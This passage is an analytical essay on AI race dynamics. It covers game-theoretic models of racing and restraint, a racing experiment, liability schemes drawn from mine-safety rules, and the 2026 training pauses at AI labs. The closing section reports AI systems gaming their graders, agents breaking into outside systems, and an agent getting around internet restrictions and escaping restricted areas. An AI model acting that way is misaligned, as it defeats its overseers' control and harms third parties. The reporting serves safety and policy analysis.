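Governments could also agree to share the prize. If the follower received half the benefits, going first would bring no advantage. A share much below half would not work well. With a disaster costing 1,000 and the launch cost of 1 in the table, the follower would need about 49.8% of the benefits for the countries to wait as long as is best for them jointly. They would also have to believe that a winner powerful enough to dominate the world would keep its promise to share.

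Monitoring could calm a race in its early stages. A country that can see its rival is years from launching can take the time to test its own system. But if it sees that the rival is almost ready, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. Armstrong and his co-authors' finding about information points to a similar danger.

### When holding back is stable

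*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), seems at first to contradict Tan. It found that a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable, so that neither country gains by abandoning it.

In their model, two countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. When only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than half.

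Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is zero and *x* is 20%. The table gives one country's average payoff.

| | Its rival keeps to a normal pace | Its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to a normal pace | 5 | 2 − *c* |
| It accelerates | 8 − *c* | 5 − *c* |

If *c* is 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 4, although they would have got 5 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by not cooperating even though both would be better off if they cooperated. If *c* is above 3, a country whose rival is holding back does better to hold back as well. In general, restraint is stable when *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is what a country gains by breaking away from a cautious rival.

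However, when the rival accelerates, *c* appears in both of the country's options and cancels, as in Tan's model. Accelerating is then better by 3 even if *c* is a million. The two models therefore differ less in their mathematics than in what each country expects the other to do. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. But a race can also slow down, and a country that sees its rival slowing down has reason to slow down too.

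Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the danger as equally great whether one country accelerates or both do. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country that accelerates alongside its rival adds to the danger both face. Suppose each country would suffer 100 units of harm if one project accelerated and 104 if both did. In the example, the extra 4 units would outweigh the benefit of accelerating, so a country would do better to keep to a normal pace even if its rival accelerated.

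They also studied countries that choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI, so ordinary profits along the way matter too. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, and that a country earns 1 more per round by accelerating alone than it would if both held back. If the countries pick a strategy and keep to it, restraint is stable only if *c* is above 12 rather than 3. If they can respond to each other, each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. This may make restraint easier to sustain, but only if they can detect cheating.

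Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the contest a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the assumption used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also implies that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, found that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

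### A race that nobody should want to win

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued for years that the contest to build AI may not be an arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three simple games. In one, an ordinary arms race, each player owns property worth 10 and building weapons costs 1. A player with more weapons than the other takes all the other's property. Building is always the better choice, so both players build and each ends up 1 poorer. In another, which Grace calls the suicide race, any building destroys both players' property. A player who builds loses 11, the property plus the cost of building, while a player who holds back loses at most 10, so neither has any reason to build.

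In her third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and a 50% chance of putting the players back in the arms race. If the rival holds back, a player loses 1 on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, the player loses 6 by building too and 10 by holding back. Each player therefore does best by doing whatever the rival does.

Changing the chance of destruction shows where each kind of game begins and ends.

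| Chance that building destroys both players' property | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

In these games, destruction is no worse for a player than defeat. If destruction meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, mutual restraint would be stable at any risk above about 0.9%, down from 45%. The 90% limit would not change, because a player whose rival is building faces the possible loss of 1,000 whether or not it builds too. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore help two cautious players stay cautious even when the risk is low, but it does little to restrain a player who is sure the other will build.

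Grace says her numbers are invented. Besides building or holding back, real players can do safety research that their rivals can use. In a more detailed model, Grace assumes that an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and that the rival spends nothing on safety. A player who works only on safety gives up her 50% chance of winning, but half of her safety work carries over to the rival. Under these assumptions, working only on safety is still the player's best choice.

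If the danger falls in proportion, her work cuts the rival's risk from 7% to 3.5%. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 1,000 from a disaster, her even chance of winning was worth about 4.7, and by giving it up she avoids an expected loss of 35. This is the same reversal as in the test of Tan's model, but here she causes it by making her rival safer. The result depends on the rival using her research. Grace also admits that her models are flawed and that modest changes to the assumptions can alter the result.

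In a 2023 Time article, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint, and reasons that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. He is acting on Tan's saviour premium, and Bob may well be thinking the same about him.

Her post *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies bring in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A neighbour's haste is little evidence of what is in one's own horse, so copying it makes little sense. But the comparison fits local AI accidents better than extinction, because the soldiers in a Trojan horse mainly threaten the city that lets them in. A city that left its horse outside would be much safer than its neighbours, whereas a country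 that refused to build superintelligence might not be much safer than the countries that built it.

Grace also doubts that people need a world government or a treaty to hold back from building a dangerous technology. She points out that people all over the world avoid eating sand because almost nobody wants to eat it. If everyone understood that a machine would probably kill its makers, they might avoid building it for the same reason. She adds that many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement, although she thinks these technologies would have made them more competitive.

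These examples show that competition does not force countries to develop every useful technology. They are less reassuring about a technology that might let its first owner dominate other countries, since human cloning raised no such fear. The comparison with sand also assumes that governments agree about the danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 1% may still think the technology is worth racing for, even if a rival that puts the risk at 50% does not.

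### What each side believes about the other

In most of these models, a country's best choice depends on whether its rival is racing, which it may not know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and urges the United States not to provoke it into doing so. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. If China was not racing then, such a programme could give it a reason to start.

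The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to judge a rival from outside. Fear of a German bomb helped launch it, but Germany never came close to building one. The physicists could not have known this at the start, and waiting for proof might have been disastrous if Germany had been close. By the time they had better information, the project had taken on enough other purposes that almost nobody left.

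Governments may also overestimate what they would gain by developing AI first. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that spying would quickly erase any country's lead. If a follower could copy the leader's system within months, a country would lose less by waiting. The follower might also have less reason to do its own safety research, although it could learn from the leader's mistakes if they were survivable.

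Rendall and colleagues suggest that politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. This would make a government less willing to attack a rival's AI programme but also less worried about losing control of its own. Even if the shared danger did not cancel out, the government would then race because it expects to gain and does not expect to die.

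### An experiment with racing players

Real people may not choose as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who each chose between safe and unsafe development in every round of a race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved her one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional one.

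Unsafe choices also increased a player's own risk of a setback if she won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, and one who chose it half the time faced half of that.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before running the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict her choices, but it did not. Risk may still affect behavior. Players may have regarded both 60% and 90% as high, and in either group they could limit the danger by mixing safe and unsafe choices.

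After failing to confirm their predictions, the experimenters searched the data for other patterns. These exploratory findings are more tentative, because such a search can turn up patterns that arose by chance. The experimenters analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards, and found that players were considerably more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe development by roughly 80% to 90%. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would then be unsafe about 65% of the time.

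The evidence that falling behind affects players' choices is weaker than the evidence that players copy their opponents, although the paper's title emphasizes falling behind. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development. This result was barely significant when the analysis included players' first choices and not significant when it left them out. The pattern also did not hold after a player had just made an unsafe choice herself. Players who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later, which may mean that some people were bolder from the start.

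It is also unclear why players followed their opponents. They may have feared losing, wanted revenge, or taken the other player's boldness as a sign that unsafe development was a good idea. It would help to pair each participant with a computer that made safe and unsafe choices at random, since its choices could not be a response to the participant's. Half the participants could be told that the choices were random, so they would have no reason to learn from them or resent them but could still fear losing.

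The experiment does not test Tan's cancellation, because each player's unsafe choices endangered only herself. In that respect she was more like a steamboat captain than the developer of a technology that could kill everyone. Tan's model implies that private danger should deter people, so the lack of a difference between 60% and 90% is, if anything, slight evidence against his view that private liability would slow a race. But participants risked only a setback in a game, presumably with some money at stake, and people may react quite differently to a risk of death.

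A direct test would make the setback private for half the pairs and shared for the others, with one player's failure also harming her opponent in the shared condition. The experimenters could then double the size of the loss while keeping its probability the same. If Tan is right, the larger loss should make players more careful when it is private but have little effect when it is shared and they are sure their opponent will go ahead. Telling some players that their opponent had only an even chance of going ahead should make them more careful again.

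## Rules that make decision-makers share the danger

A government that doesn't trust people to be careful with other people's lives can order them to share the danger. China has tried this with the managers of its coal mines since 2005. A government can also leave decision-makers physically safe but take their money, jobs or freedom if they cause a disaster. In both cases the stake comes from a law rather than the technology, so people who dislike the law will look for ways around it.

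### Owners who lived beside their powder mills

The du Pont family shared the danger of its business without any government order. In 1802 it began building gunpowder mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware. The family's large house overlooked the powder yards, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *The du Ponts*. Before the mills closed in 1921, they had 288 explosions, about one every five months, which killed 228 people in total.

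The victims included members of the du Pont family. According to the Center for Land Use Interpretation, an explosion in 1818 killed 34 workers and seriously injured founder Irénée du Pont's wife. Another explosion, in 1857, killed Alexis du Pont and six other people. Alexis had once told a visiting preacher that anyone in the business should be ready to meet his Maker at any time.

As precautions, the du Ponts spaced the buildings apart and gave the mills thick granite walls on three sides. But after each explosion they rebuilt and carried on. They seem to have known the danger well and thought the business was worth it.

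This record doesn't show how many more people would have died if the owners had lived in Philadelphia. Perhaps no one at the time could make gunpowder without explosions. A fair test would compare deaths per ton of powder at mills whose owners lived on site with deaths per ton at mills whose owners lived elsewhere. Financial risk would still complicate the comparison, since absent owners also lost their buildings in an explosion.

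The du Ponts' homes beside the mills also exposed them only to explosions there, which gave them no personal reason to prevent explosions elsewhere. In May 1854, three of the family's wagons carrying 450 kegs of powder blew up on a street in Wilmington, killing the drivers and two bystanders. Hagley Museum and Library's *The Dangers of Transporting Powder* reports that angry citizens demanded justice against both the company and its owners.

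### China's order to mine managers

Accidents killed more than 2,700 Chinese miners in the first half of 2005. That November, the national work safety regulator ordered at least one manager to go down and come up with every shift, according to AFP's *China bosses sent down mines in new safety drill* (2005). Under pressure from the state, 4,578 local officials had declared 653 million yuan of investments in mines. Critics said these investments encouraged local governments to collude with mine managers.

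The order apparently had little effect, because Premier Wen Jiabao issued much the same one in July 2010. By early September, five more accidents had trapped 49 workers with no managers present, according to Shine's *New rule*. One August flood in the north-east trapped two dozen workers, and the only two people who escaped were managers. A reporter asked whether they had been in the mine at all. The state news agency commented bitterly that "every boss who goes into the shaft is a god", as quoted in Claims Journal's *China Takes Safety Steps But Mines Still Deadly*.

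A detailed rule, the State Administration of Work Safety's *煤矿领导带班下井及安全监督检查规定* (2010), took effect that October. It applies to the head of a mine, the rest of its leadership and its deputy chief engineers. One of them must go underground with every shift, look for hazards and order everyone out if danger appears. The mine must post that person's name at the pit entrance. If no leader goes down, the miners may refuse to go, and the mine may not cut their pay or dismiss them for it.

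The table lists the main penalties when no leader is underground, under the rule as amended in 2015. China grades accidents partly by the number of deaths.

| What happens while no leader is underground | Fine on the mine | Fine on its head |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | 150,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
| Accident with fewer than 3 deaths | 500,000 yuan | 30% of last year's income |
| 3 to 9 deaths | 1 million yuan | 40% |
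| 10 to 29 deaths | 5 million yuan | 60% |
| 30 or more deaths | 20 million yuan | 80% |

World Coal's *China introduces mine safety rule* reported that in 2010 the largest fine on a Chinese mine was 5 million yuan, and that managers could also be banned for life from supervising mines.

China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that follows Chinese workplaces, thought the reasoning behind the rule was obvious. Managers are more likely to order an evacuation if they might die themselves. They also have the authority to stop work, which ordinary miners lack.

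But mine managers often know little about safety. David Creedy, a former mine consultant working in China, told the Associated Press that managers who were not mining engineers would be unable to find problems or suggest remedies, and that other people would have to look after them. Such a manager may have reason to act out of fear and still not know how to recognize a build-up of gas.

The rule also exposes the head of a mine to only a small part of the danger. He must go down for at least five shifts a month, or 60 a year. In a mine with 100 miners who each work 300 shifts a year, the miners work 30,000 shifts, 500 times his minimum. A selfish head deciding whether to pay for better ventilation would count only the reduction in his own risk, a tiny fraction of the total benefit. His exposure should matter more if he smells smoke during a shift and has to decide whether to evacuate, because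 he is then in as much danger as anyone else.

### How managers stayed above ground

Before the rule took effect, a private mine in Guangxi, in southern China, promoted seven people to "assistant mine heads" and gave them the job of going underground. Its bosses said they were busy with business on the surface. Shine's *Rule ruse* reports that an official in charge of coal mine safety in the region agreed with them. The national regulator disagreed and soon banned the practice, according to AFP's *China bans mine bosses from sending assistants down shafts* (2010).

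The assistants held work safety certificates and may have been better than their bosses at spotting hazards. They would have faced the danger, but they probably could not have stopped production against the owners' wishes.

Other managers formally resigned, promoted miners into their old posts and kept their power. The rule made this easier because it identified leaders mainly by position. A separate State Council regulation, *国务院关于预防煤矿生产安全事故的特别规定*, is broader. It places the main responsibility for preventing accidents on the heads of mining companies and counts the people who actually control the companies among them, so a manager cannot escape the definition just by changing his job title.

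Some managers lied about being underground. In November 2011, a gas explosion at an illegal mine in Yunnan killed 35 workers. The manager on duty smudged dust on his face and told investigators that he had escaped through a tunnel. According to state radio, he had been asleep outside the mine.

For *China Mines Skirt Safety Rule*, Radio Free Asia journalists checked official accident reports in 2012 and found only one accident that year, among dozens, in which a manager was trapped, hurt or killed. He and a safety inspector were checking the ventilation with eight workers at the time, not accompanying a production shift.

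A single month of such reports would prove little. RFA counted at least 60 deaths in the latest month. If one in 50 people underground were a manager and deaths were random, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the 60 was a manager. Many months with hardly any managers among the victims are harder to explain by luck. But Tim Wright, a specialist on China's coal industry then at the University of Sheffield, pointed out that the safest mines might be obeying the rule and avoiding accidents, so managers who went underground would rarely appear in accident reports. He still took the reports as a sign that many mines were disobeying.

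Weak enforcement plausibly leads managers to follow the rule in safer mines, where they are least needed underground, and to break it in dangerous ones. Suppose the manager of a dangerous mine has a one-in-100,000 chance of dying on each shift underground and would pay 500 yuan to avoid it. If inspectors catch one absence in 50 and fine him 10,000 yuan, staying away costs him 200 yuan on average, so he stays away. In a mine ten times safer, he would pay only 50 yuan to avoid the danger, so he goes down.

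This would change if inspectors caught one absence in ten. Staying away would then cost him an average of 1,000 yuan each time, and since he would have to go down the mine, he would have a reason to make it safer.

### Why coal deaths fell in China

Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concluded that safety in China's coal mines had improved dramatically since 2003, and that it was almost impossible that the official figures showed progress where there was none. He credited economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's financial health, but thought government policy was central to the speed and size of the improvement.

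Government policy included much more than the 2010 rule that sent managers underground. Officially reported deaths fell by about 18% between 2008 and 2009, before the rule, and by 19% between 2010 and 2011, just after it. The rule made no visible difference if we look only at these figures.

Closing small mines probably saved many lives. In 2012, small mines produced a third of China's coal but had two-thirds of its fatal accidents, about four times as many per ton as larger mines. If the larger mines had produced all the coal at their own accident rate, there would have been half as many fatal accidents, even if no manager had gone underground. Wright also credited better ventilation and the extraction of explosive gas. From April 2012, mines with a lot of gas had to spend at least 30 yuan per ton of coal on safety.

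Independent inspectors may have helped too. *政企合谋与矿难* (Nie and Jiang, 2011) studied deaths in major state-owned mines between 1995 and 2005. It treated the background of the deputy governor in charge of safety, such as whether he came from the province, as a sign of likely collusion between officials and mines. Collusion was linked to higher death rates from 1998 to 2002, when provincial governments managed the mines, but the link was no longer significant after 2003, when the national safety inspectors became independent of local governments.

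No economist appears to have published an estimate of how many lives the underground rule saved. The rule applied to every coal mine at once, so there is no obvious group of exempt mines to compare against. Other measures also began in 2010. Under one of them, higher authorities publicly list safety cases and supervise how local officials handle them. Wang (2021), in *挂牌督办改善地方安全生产治理效果了吗？*, found that this measure reduced workplace deaths relative to economic output in the cities of Guangdong province.

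Researchers could still use the mines' own records to check whether a mine head's fear for his own life helps keep the mine safe. Mines must plan their leaders' shifts each month and keep underground tracking data for at least a year. If the head's fear matters, the mine should carry out more repairs just before his shifts underground than before his deputies'. If the numbers are equal, his fear is probably not what keeps the mine safe.

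Wright told RFA in 2012 that the rule was probably not the best way to improve safety, and that managers had ignored it where they could. The government kept the rule, and a guide for mine inspectors on collecting evidence (Chinese government, 2018) still listed breaches of it among the main types of violation.

Profit also remained a strong incentive. In February 2023, when coal prices were high and mines were producing beyond their capacity, a collapse at an opencast mine in Inner Mongolia killed 53 people, according to the Huainan government's *《关于防范遏制矿山领域重特大生产安全事故的硬措施》解读*, a commentary on new safety measures.

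### Penalties larger than the offender can pay

Managers who stay above ground may also become more careful if accidents cost them more. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examines American mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. Its premise is that a disaster makes future accidents more costly for every mine nearby. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates at these mines fell by 18% to 80%, depending on the type of accident, and productivity fell by 11%.

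The mines therefore became safer but produced less, even though American law does not require their managers to go underground. The managers may have feared penalties, but a nearby disaster might also have convinced them that their own mines were more dangerous than they had thought.

Financial penalties are limited because a court cannot take more from an offender than he has. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Someone who might cause more harm than he can pay for will take too few precautions, because he ignores any harm beyond his wealth.

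Suppose a factory owner has $2 million, and an explosion at his factory would do $50 million of damage. He can spend $100,000 to lower its probability from 5% to 1%. This would reduce the expected damage by $2 million, but it would reduce his own expected loss by only $80,000, because he can't lose more than he has. So he refuses. Doubling the penalty to $100 million wouldn't change his decision, because he still couldn't pay more than $2 million.

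One partial remedy is to make owners liable for more than they invested. The bank described earlier had shares worth $5 million, and its owners gained by taking a gamble equally likely to earn $10 million or lose $20 million. Under a rule called double liability, they would have to pay up to another $5 million if the bank failed. The gamble would then leave them either with $15 million or owing $5 million. That averages $5 million, the same as they had before, so they would no longer gain by gambling, provided they had the money to pay.

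Debt creates a similar problem. An owner who has borrowed most of the value of a mine has little of his own money to lose if an accident closes it. In *Financial Leverage and Employee Death*, Nie and Zhao (2015) found from 22,076 yearly observations of Chinese coal-mining firms that those with more debt invested less in safety and had more deaths. This fits Shavell's theory, but a simpler explanation is that large interest payments may leave a firm without enough cash for safety equipment.

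The heads of AI companies are far richer than mine owners, but they could cause far greater harm. An Anthropic founder with $21 billion could pay only about one seven-hundredth of the $14.2 trillion cost of an accident that killed a million people. If he cared only about his expected wealth, he would spend at most $210 million, or 1% of his fortune, to make such an accident one percentage point less likely. That reduction would be worth $142 billion to everyone else.

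Fear of ruin would make a founder more careful than this calculation suggests. Once the founder in the earlier example had put $280 million away, he would accept up to a 14% chance of losing his company, compared with 6.5% before. If a court could take that money too and leave him with $1 million, his limit would return to about 6.5%. Personal liability may therefore make a founder much more careful, even though it could never compensate the victims.

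Governments can also imprison people who have no money left to lose. In Britain, a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail faces up to seven years in prison. But a prison sentence can take no more than the rest of a manager's life, so the harm from the worst disasters exceeds this penalty too.

### Taking the money before a launch

No court would be left to award damages after human extinction, so Tan proposes that a regulator require developers to place a large sum with an independent custodian, or in a catastrophe bond, before deploying AGI. A developer that deployed the system without a safety certificate from independent experts would lose the money, whether or not a disaster followed.

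Unlike a shared disaster, the deposit does not cancel out of the decision to launch, because only the developer that launches can lose it. With the same symbols as before, and *F* for the private loss if the system proves unsafe, launching first beats coming second when *V* is above

(*I* + *pF*) / (1 − *p*),

assuming that the follower gets none of the benefits.

In the earlier example, where launching cost 1 and there was a 10% chance of a disaster that cost each country 1,000, a country would launch first for any prize above 1.1. A private liability of 1,000 raises that threshold to about 112. A liability of 2,000 raises it to about 223, the point at which a launch is worth the risk for the two countries together. In general, the liability has to be 2*D*, twice what the disaster costs each country. Tan shows that this closes the suicide region.

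Tan acknowledges that no one could pay such a deposit, but a much smaller liability might still stop a particular launch, because it only has to outweigh the prize. If the prize is worth 10, a liability of 80, a twenty-fifth of 2*D*, is enough to make a country indifferent between launching and waiting. Tan's formula charges the developer only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time in this example. In the scheme he describes, however, an uncertified developer always forfeits the deposit. The deposit could therefore be only 8, because a certain loss of 8 deters as well as a 10% chance of losing 80.

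Tan also answers the objection that liability is useless against extinction because no one would be left to enforce it. The deposit works beforehand, when the developer decides whether to launch without a certificate. He argues that the developer cannot tell then whether a faulty system would cause a survivable accident or kill everyone, since both would come from the same failure to make it safe. A penalty that gets the developer to fix that failure therefore makes both outcomes less likely.

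This is a good argument if small and large disasters have the same causes. An AI system that cuts off a hospital's power by mistake and one that deliberately hides its aims until it can take over may need different tests, and a certificate based on the first test would be weak evidence about the second danger. The argument also depends on the certifier's skill. If independent experts cannot recognize an unsafe system, a developer can obtain a certificate, keep its deposit and still cause a catastrophe.

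Tan concedes that a country might rationally give up its deposit if winning the race would let it dominate the world, so he also wants countries to share the benefits. And it is hard to see who could hold a deposit from the United States or China against its will. The scheme looks more practical for companies, since a government can refuse to let them operate until they pay.

### Personal penalties for the heads of AI companies

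An order to share the physical danger, like China's for mine managers, would do nothing to prevent human extinction, because AI executives would die anyway. It would hardly help with smaller disasters either, because a government cannot make an executive depend on every hospital and power station that his company's software might disrupt.

Existing AI laws mostly rely on fines, which the company pays. California's AI whistleblower law also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, for instance when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. An Anthropic founder who owns about 1.3% of the company would bear about $13,000 of such a fine through his shares. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company pays these too, and they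 affect its executives only through the share price, their pay or their jobs.

If a law took 80% of an executive's salary from the previous year, the top rate in the Chinese mining rule, Sam Altman would lose about $61,000. A penalty based on income would hardly affect a founder with a small salary and billions of dollars in shares.

Putting the shares themselves at risk would make more sense. A law could require executives to leave a large part of their shares with a custodian for several years after each major launch, and to forfeit those shares if the company had launched without passing independent safety tests. This would be a personal version of Tan's deposit, and it would stop founders from putting their money out of reach before any harm appeared. The law would have to apply to whoever controls the launch decision, whatever that person's title, to prevent executives from escaping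 as the mine managers did.

Such a law might encourage executives to hide problems. Chinese police have detained many mine managers and local officials for covering up accidents, under-reporting deaths or failing to call for help within the required hour. An AI executive who could lose his fortune for knowingly launching a dangerous system would have a reason to avoid any test that might reveal the danger, so the law would also need to punish him for failing to test. The Chinese rule similarly fines mines that do not keep records of their leaders' shifts.

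Severe penalties could also change who runs these companies. Someone who thinks her company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster may refuse a job that could ruin her or send her to prison, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will take it. Regulators could reduce this problem by protecting executives who had disclosed their test results and followed the certifier's advice, even if an accident happened later. A cautious person could then take the job without risking ruin or prison over a danger she might not be able to remove.

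## What the leaders of AI companies have said and done

For now, the heads of AI companies respond mainly to the personal stakes they already have. Several have publicly estimated how likely a disaster is, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work over safety problems. Their statements and decisions are the most direct evidence of how people behave when they believe their own technology could kill them.

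### Estimates of catastrophe and of extinction

In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, estimated the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. The If Anyone Builds It essay quotes his estimate as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Extinction would kill Legg too, but such a wide range suggests that he had little idea how likely it was, and his estimate assumes that someone has already built human-level AI.

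Dario Amodei's best-known estimate, from a 2023 interview, includes disasters short of extinction. He put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would presumably count. He did not say how much of that risk was extinction. In January 2026, he again warned of civilization-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

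A selfish developer should care a great deal about this difference. If a catastrophe of the kind Amodei described had a one-in-five chance of killing him, his own risk of death would be 2% to 5%. A second fortune would improve the life of the founder in the earlier example by only 1%, so he should refuse that gamble if he stands to gain only money. But someone with 50 years to live who expects AI to add another 20 could accept a risk of up to 29%. If the risk were 50%, Legg's upper figure, the extra 20 years would not be enough to justify the gamble for anyone who already had more than 20 years left.

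A rich developer might also be able to lower his own risk. A remote house with stored food and a private doctor could help him survive a pandemic or a long power cut. If it halved his chance of dying, he would have half as much selfish reason to prevent the catastrophe. A refuge would not help against an AI that was able and determined to kill everyone, so it weakens the self-interest argument only for catastrophes that some people could survive.

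Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave no probability of extinction, which could be low even if machine intelligence was the greatest threat.

Elon Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" before he started his own AI company, xAI. In his June 2025 remarks about being a participant rather than a spectator, he said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". If his account is accurate, fear held him back for some time, until he concluded that his own restraint would not prevent the danger. By the time he gave this account, he had also acquired a large financial interest in AI.

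In his other remark that year, about wanting to be alive to see what happens, Musk first predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be. He seems to have meant that he would value witnessing the arrival of superintelligence even if it ended badly, which would make a disaster slightly less of a loss to him. But this was a spoken remark, and he may have been half joking.

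Warnings like these can also be good for business. Quartz called Amodei's January essay partly a "positioning statement". A company that says its technology is powerful enough to damage civilization is also telling investors that the technology is powerful. But such warnings also invite regulation, so commercial motives alone can explain them only if the extra investment is worth more to the company than the freedom it may lose.

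### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic began stopping some of its work months before either company's AI systems caused a public scandal. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two problems with the practice tasks the company used for reinforcement learning. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started to earn rewards by fooling its graders. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that never mentioned one.

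In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month because its staff were producing them faster than anyone could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

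OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to one of its models around the middle of the year and wrote new tests, after staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The model could work on a problem for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

The longer pauses began after July. That month, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems.

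On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI suspended any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

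The table shows the main pauses from July onwards, according to the two companies.

| Company and trigger | What it stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: the attack and Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
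| Anthropic: Claude's entry into outside systems | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training | Most training and the outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: an agent that got around internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October, except for the model involved |

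These pauses delayed the models but mostly did not prevent their release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI then released the model to a limited set of users. However, it abandoned the model that got around its internet restrictions in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would not resume training that model, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

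The September pause was broader than the summer one but shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which counts from 20 September, when the company stopped the affected training run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt the other work to 25 September, so by that count the full pause lasted six days.

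OpenAI used those days to let teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from their restricted areas, moved between systems and reached the live internet, which showed that OpenAI's summer repairs had left serious weaknesses. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found several weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the organisations had not verified this.

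OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. It estimated that monitoring the company's models took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, but it gave no figure for the money lost.

If the leading companies are a few months apart, as Bostrom says, a two-week pause would rarely cost a company its lead, especially while its main rival was also holding back some work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judged that Anthropic's pause in training was probably smaller than OpenAI's. Both companies have shown that they will accept weeks of delay, but neither has had to show whether it would accept a year.

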